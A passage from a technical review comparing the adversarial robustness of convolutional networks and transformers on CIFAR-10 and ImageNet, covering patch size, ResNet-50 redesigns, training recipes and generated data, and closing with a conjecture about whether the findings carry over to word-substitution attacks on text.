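The most direct test of attention replaced attention stages in CoAtNet with convolutional ones. The worst-case score was 30.3% with three attention stages, 26.7% with one and 27.6% with none. Even without attention, CoAtNet scored almost twice ResNet's 14.3%, so most of its advantage over ResNet comes from something other than attention.

Patch size is a better candidate. Liu and colleagues trained PVTv2 on CIFAR-10 with patches 4, 2 and 1 pixels wide:

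| Model | Clean | AutoAttack, ℓ∞ | PGD, ℓ2 | PGD, ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVTv2, 4-pixel patches | 76.0 | 38.2 | 35.8 | 46.1 |
| PVTv2, 2-pixel patches | 83.8 | 44.0 | 32.5 | 39.6 |
| PVTv2, 1-pixel patches | 87.5 | 46.6 | 23.5 | 24.8 |
| ResNet, for comparison | 87.9 | 45.4 | 17.5 | 15.9 |

With single-pixel patches, which the state space models also used, PVTv2 behaved much like a convolutional network. Its clean accuracy and ℓ∞ robustness rose, and its ℓ1 advantage over ResNet fell from 30 points to 9. Liu and colleagues conjecture that small patches make the model rely on local detail, so it fits the texture of the training attack and generalises less well to other attacks. They did not test this mechanism, but the experiment shows that much of the apparent difference between layer types can come from patch size.

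### Redesigning the convolutional network

Design choices within one architecture family can matter as much as the choice of family. For *RobArch*, Peng and colleagues trained more than 150 models on ImageNet, mostly variations of ResNet-50 held to about 26 million weights. To save time, they used fast adversarial training, with one FGSM step per image and 15 passes through the data.

*Robust Principles* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) turns the results into a short list of changes to ResNet-50. The table shows clean accuracy and accuracy under ten-step PGD with an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 as the changes are added one at a time.

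| Network | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.1 | 30.6 |
| With more layers, each narrower | 57.9 | 33.9 |
| With a wider first stage that shrinks the image later | 58.0 | 34.9 |
| With squeeze-and-excitation | 60.2 | 36.4 |
| With the smooth activation function SiLU | 62.0 | 39.7 |

Squeeze-and-excitation averages each feature over the whole image and uses the averages to compute a gate for every feature. Like the adaptive scaling that helped S4 and DSS, it rescales features according to the input. The smooth activation again gave one of the largest gains. Peng and colleagues trained each network three times, and the standard deviation under PGD was at most 0.31 points, so random variation cannot explain the steps in the table.

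Some changes that looked helpful also added weights. Widening the filters from 3 by 3 to 7 by 7 pixels raised accuracy under PGD from 30.4% to 34.7% but tripled the size of the network. Other changes failed because training collapsed. A 5 by 5 filter in the first stage gave 59.6% clean accuracy and 0.1% under PGD, a sign that the network had overfitted to the single-step attack. That design might have performed quite differently with a slower training method.

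Fast adversarial training also made some modern architectures look very weak. Under the same PGD attack, ResNet-50 scored 30.4%, the transformer Swin-T 18.5% and ConvNeXt-T 10.5%. ConvNeXt-T borrows ideas from transformers but has only convolutional layers, so attention can't have caused its low score. Peng and colleagues attribute the low scores to the training recipe, because these models usually train with AdamW and very small learning rates. With a recipe tuned for it, ConvNeXt-T reached 41.6% under AutoAttack, a harder test.

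Peng and colleagues trained their final design with standard adversarial training. The next table compares it on ImageNet with XCiT, a family of transformers trained with a recipe tuned for robustness. Each cell gives clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255.

| Weights | Redesigned convolutional network | XCiT |
|---|---|---|
| 26 million | 70.2 / 44.1 | 72.3 / 41.8 |
| 46 million | 71.9 / 46.3 | 74.0 / 45.2 |
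| 104 million | 73.4 / 48.9 | 73.8 / 47.6 |

The convolutional networks lead by 1.0 to 2.4 points under AutoAttack, and the transformers lead by 0.3 to 2.2 points on clean images. With 5,000 test images, the margin of error for each attacked score is about 1.4 points, so the smaller leads could be due to chance. Redesigning the convolutional network made a far larger difference, since the ordinary ResNet-50 scored 35.0%. Scores also vary widely among transformers. ViT-B/16, with 86 million weights, scored 34.6%, seven points below the smallest XCiT.

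*RobArch* and *Robust Principles* report the same scores for their three redesigned networks, so they count as one set of experiments and not as independent confirmation.

### Extra data and recent models

On CIFAR-10, extra training images have raised robustness more than redesigning the network. In *Robust Principles*, Peng and colleagues trained a convolutional network with 267 million weights, WRN-70-16, with and without artificially generated images. These are its scores under AutoAttack at 8/255:

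| Training images | Original design | Redesigned |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only | 50.2 | 52.1 |
| With 1 million generated images | 65.0 | 66.3 |
| With 50 million generated images | 70.7 | 71.1 |

The generated images added about 19 to 20 points and the redesign at most two. The benefit of the redesign also shrank as the amount of data grew. The gain required a lot of computation, since the recipe with a million generated images alone took 400 passes through the data.

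In the same paper, a redesigned convolutional network with 67 million weights scored 65.7%, against 57.6% for the largest XCiT. The comparison is hard to interpret because the convolutional network had trained with a million generated images. Without them it scored 51.8%.

These results are from 2023, and the best scores have probably risen since. Both kinds of architecture were still in use in 2026, when *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* selected four high-performing ImageNet classifiers adversarially trained at 4/255. Two were convolutional networks, ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L, and two were transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-L. Only ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L, one from each family, also appeared on the RobustBench leaderboard. The smallest versions of these two designs were the ones that had done so badly under fast adversarial training.

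### Why results for pixels may not hold for words

Some of what helped on images may matter less for text, because image attacks can follow the gradient in small steps, while word substitution must jump between listed words. For example, a smooth activation function improves adversarial training, probably because it gives both the attack and the model better gradients. A defence that searches for substitutes by trying them out would depend less on gradient quality.

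Word substitution changes only a few positions, so it resembles an ℓ1 attack on a few pixels more than an ℓ∞ attack on all of them. If the resemblance holds, the ℓ∞ architecture rankings that dominate work on images are the wrong ones to apply to text. This is a conjecture, and the ℓ1 results depended heavily on patch size, which has no obvious counterpart in a model that takes whole words as input.

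The evidence for a label is spread differently in images and text. In a photograph of a dog, fur, ears and legs cover thousands of pixels, and a classifier can rely on local texture that repeats over much of the animal. A short review may contain only one word, such as "terrible", that reveals the writer's opinion. Averaging over many positions could dilute a small disturbance in the photograph, but it could also dilute the one word that matters in the review. The relative robustness of convolution and attention might therefore differ between images and text, even when the models are the same size and their training is well tuned. Testing this would require training matched models on both images and text, against faint changes across the whole input and against large changes in a few places.
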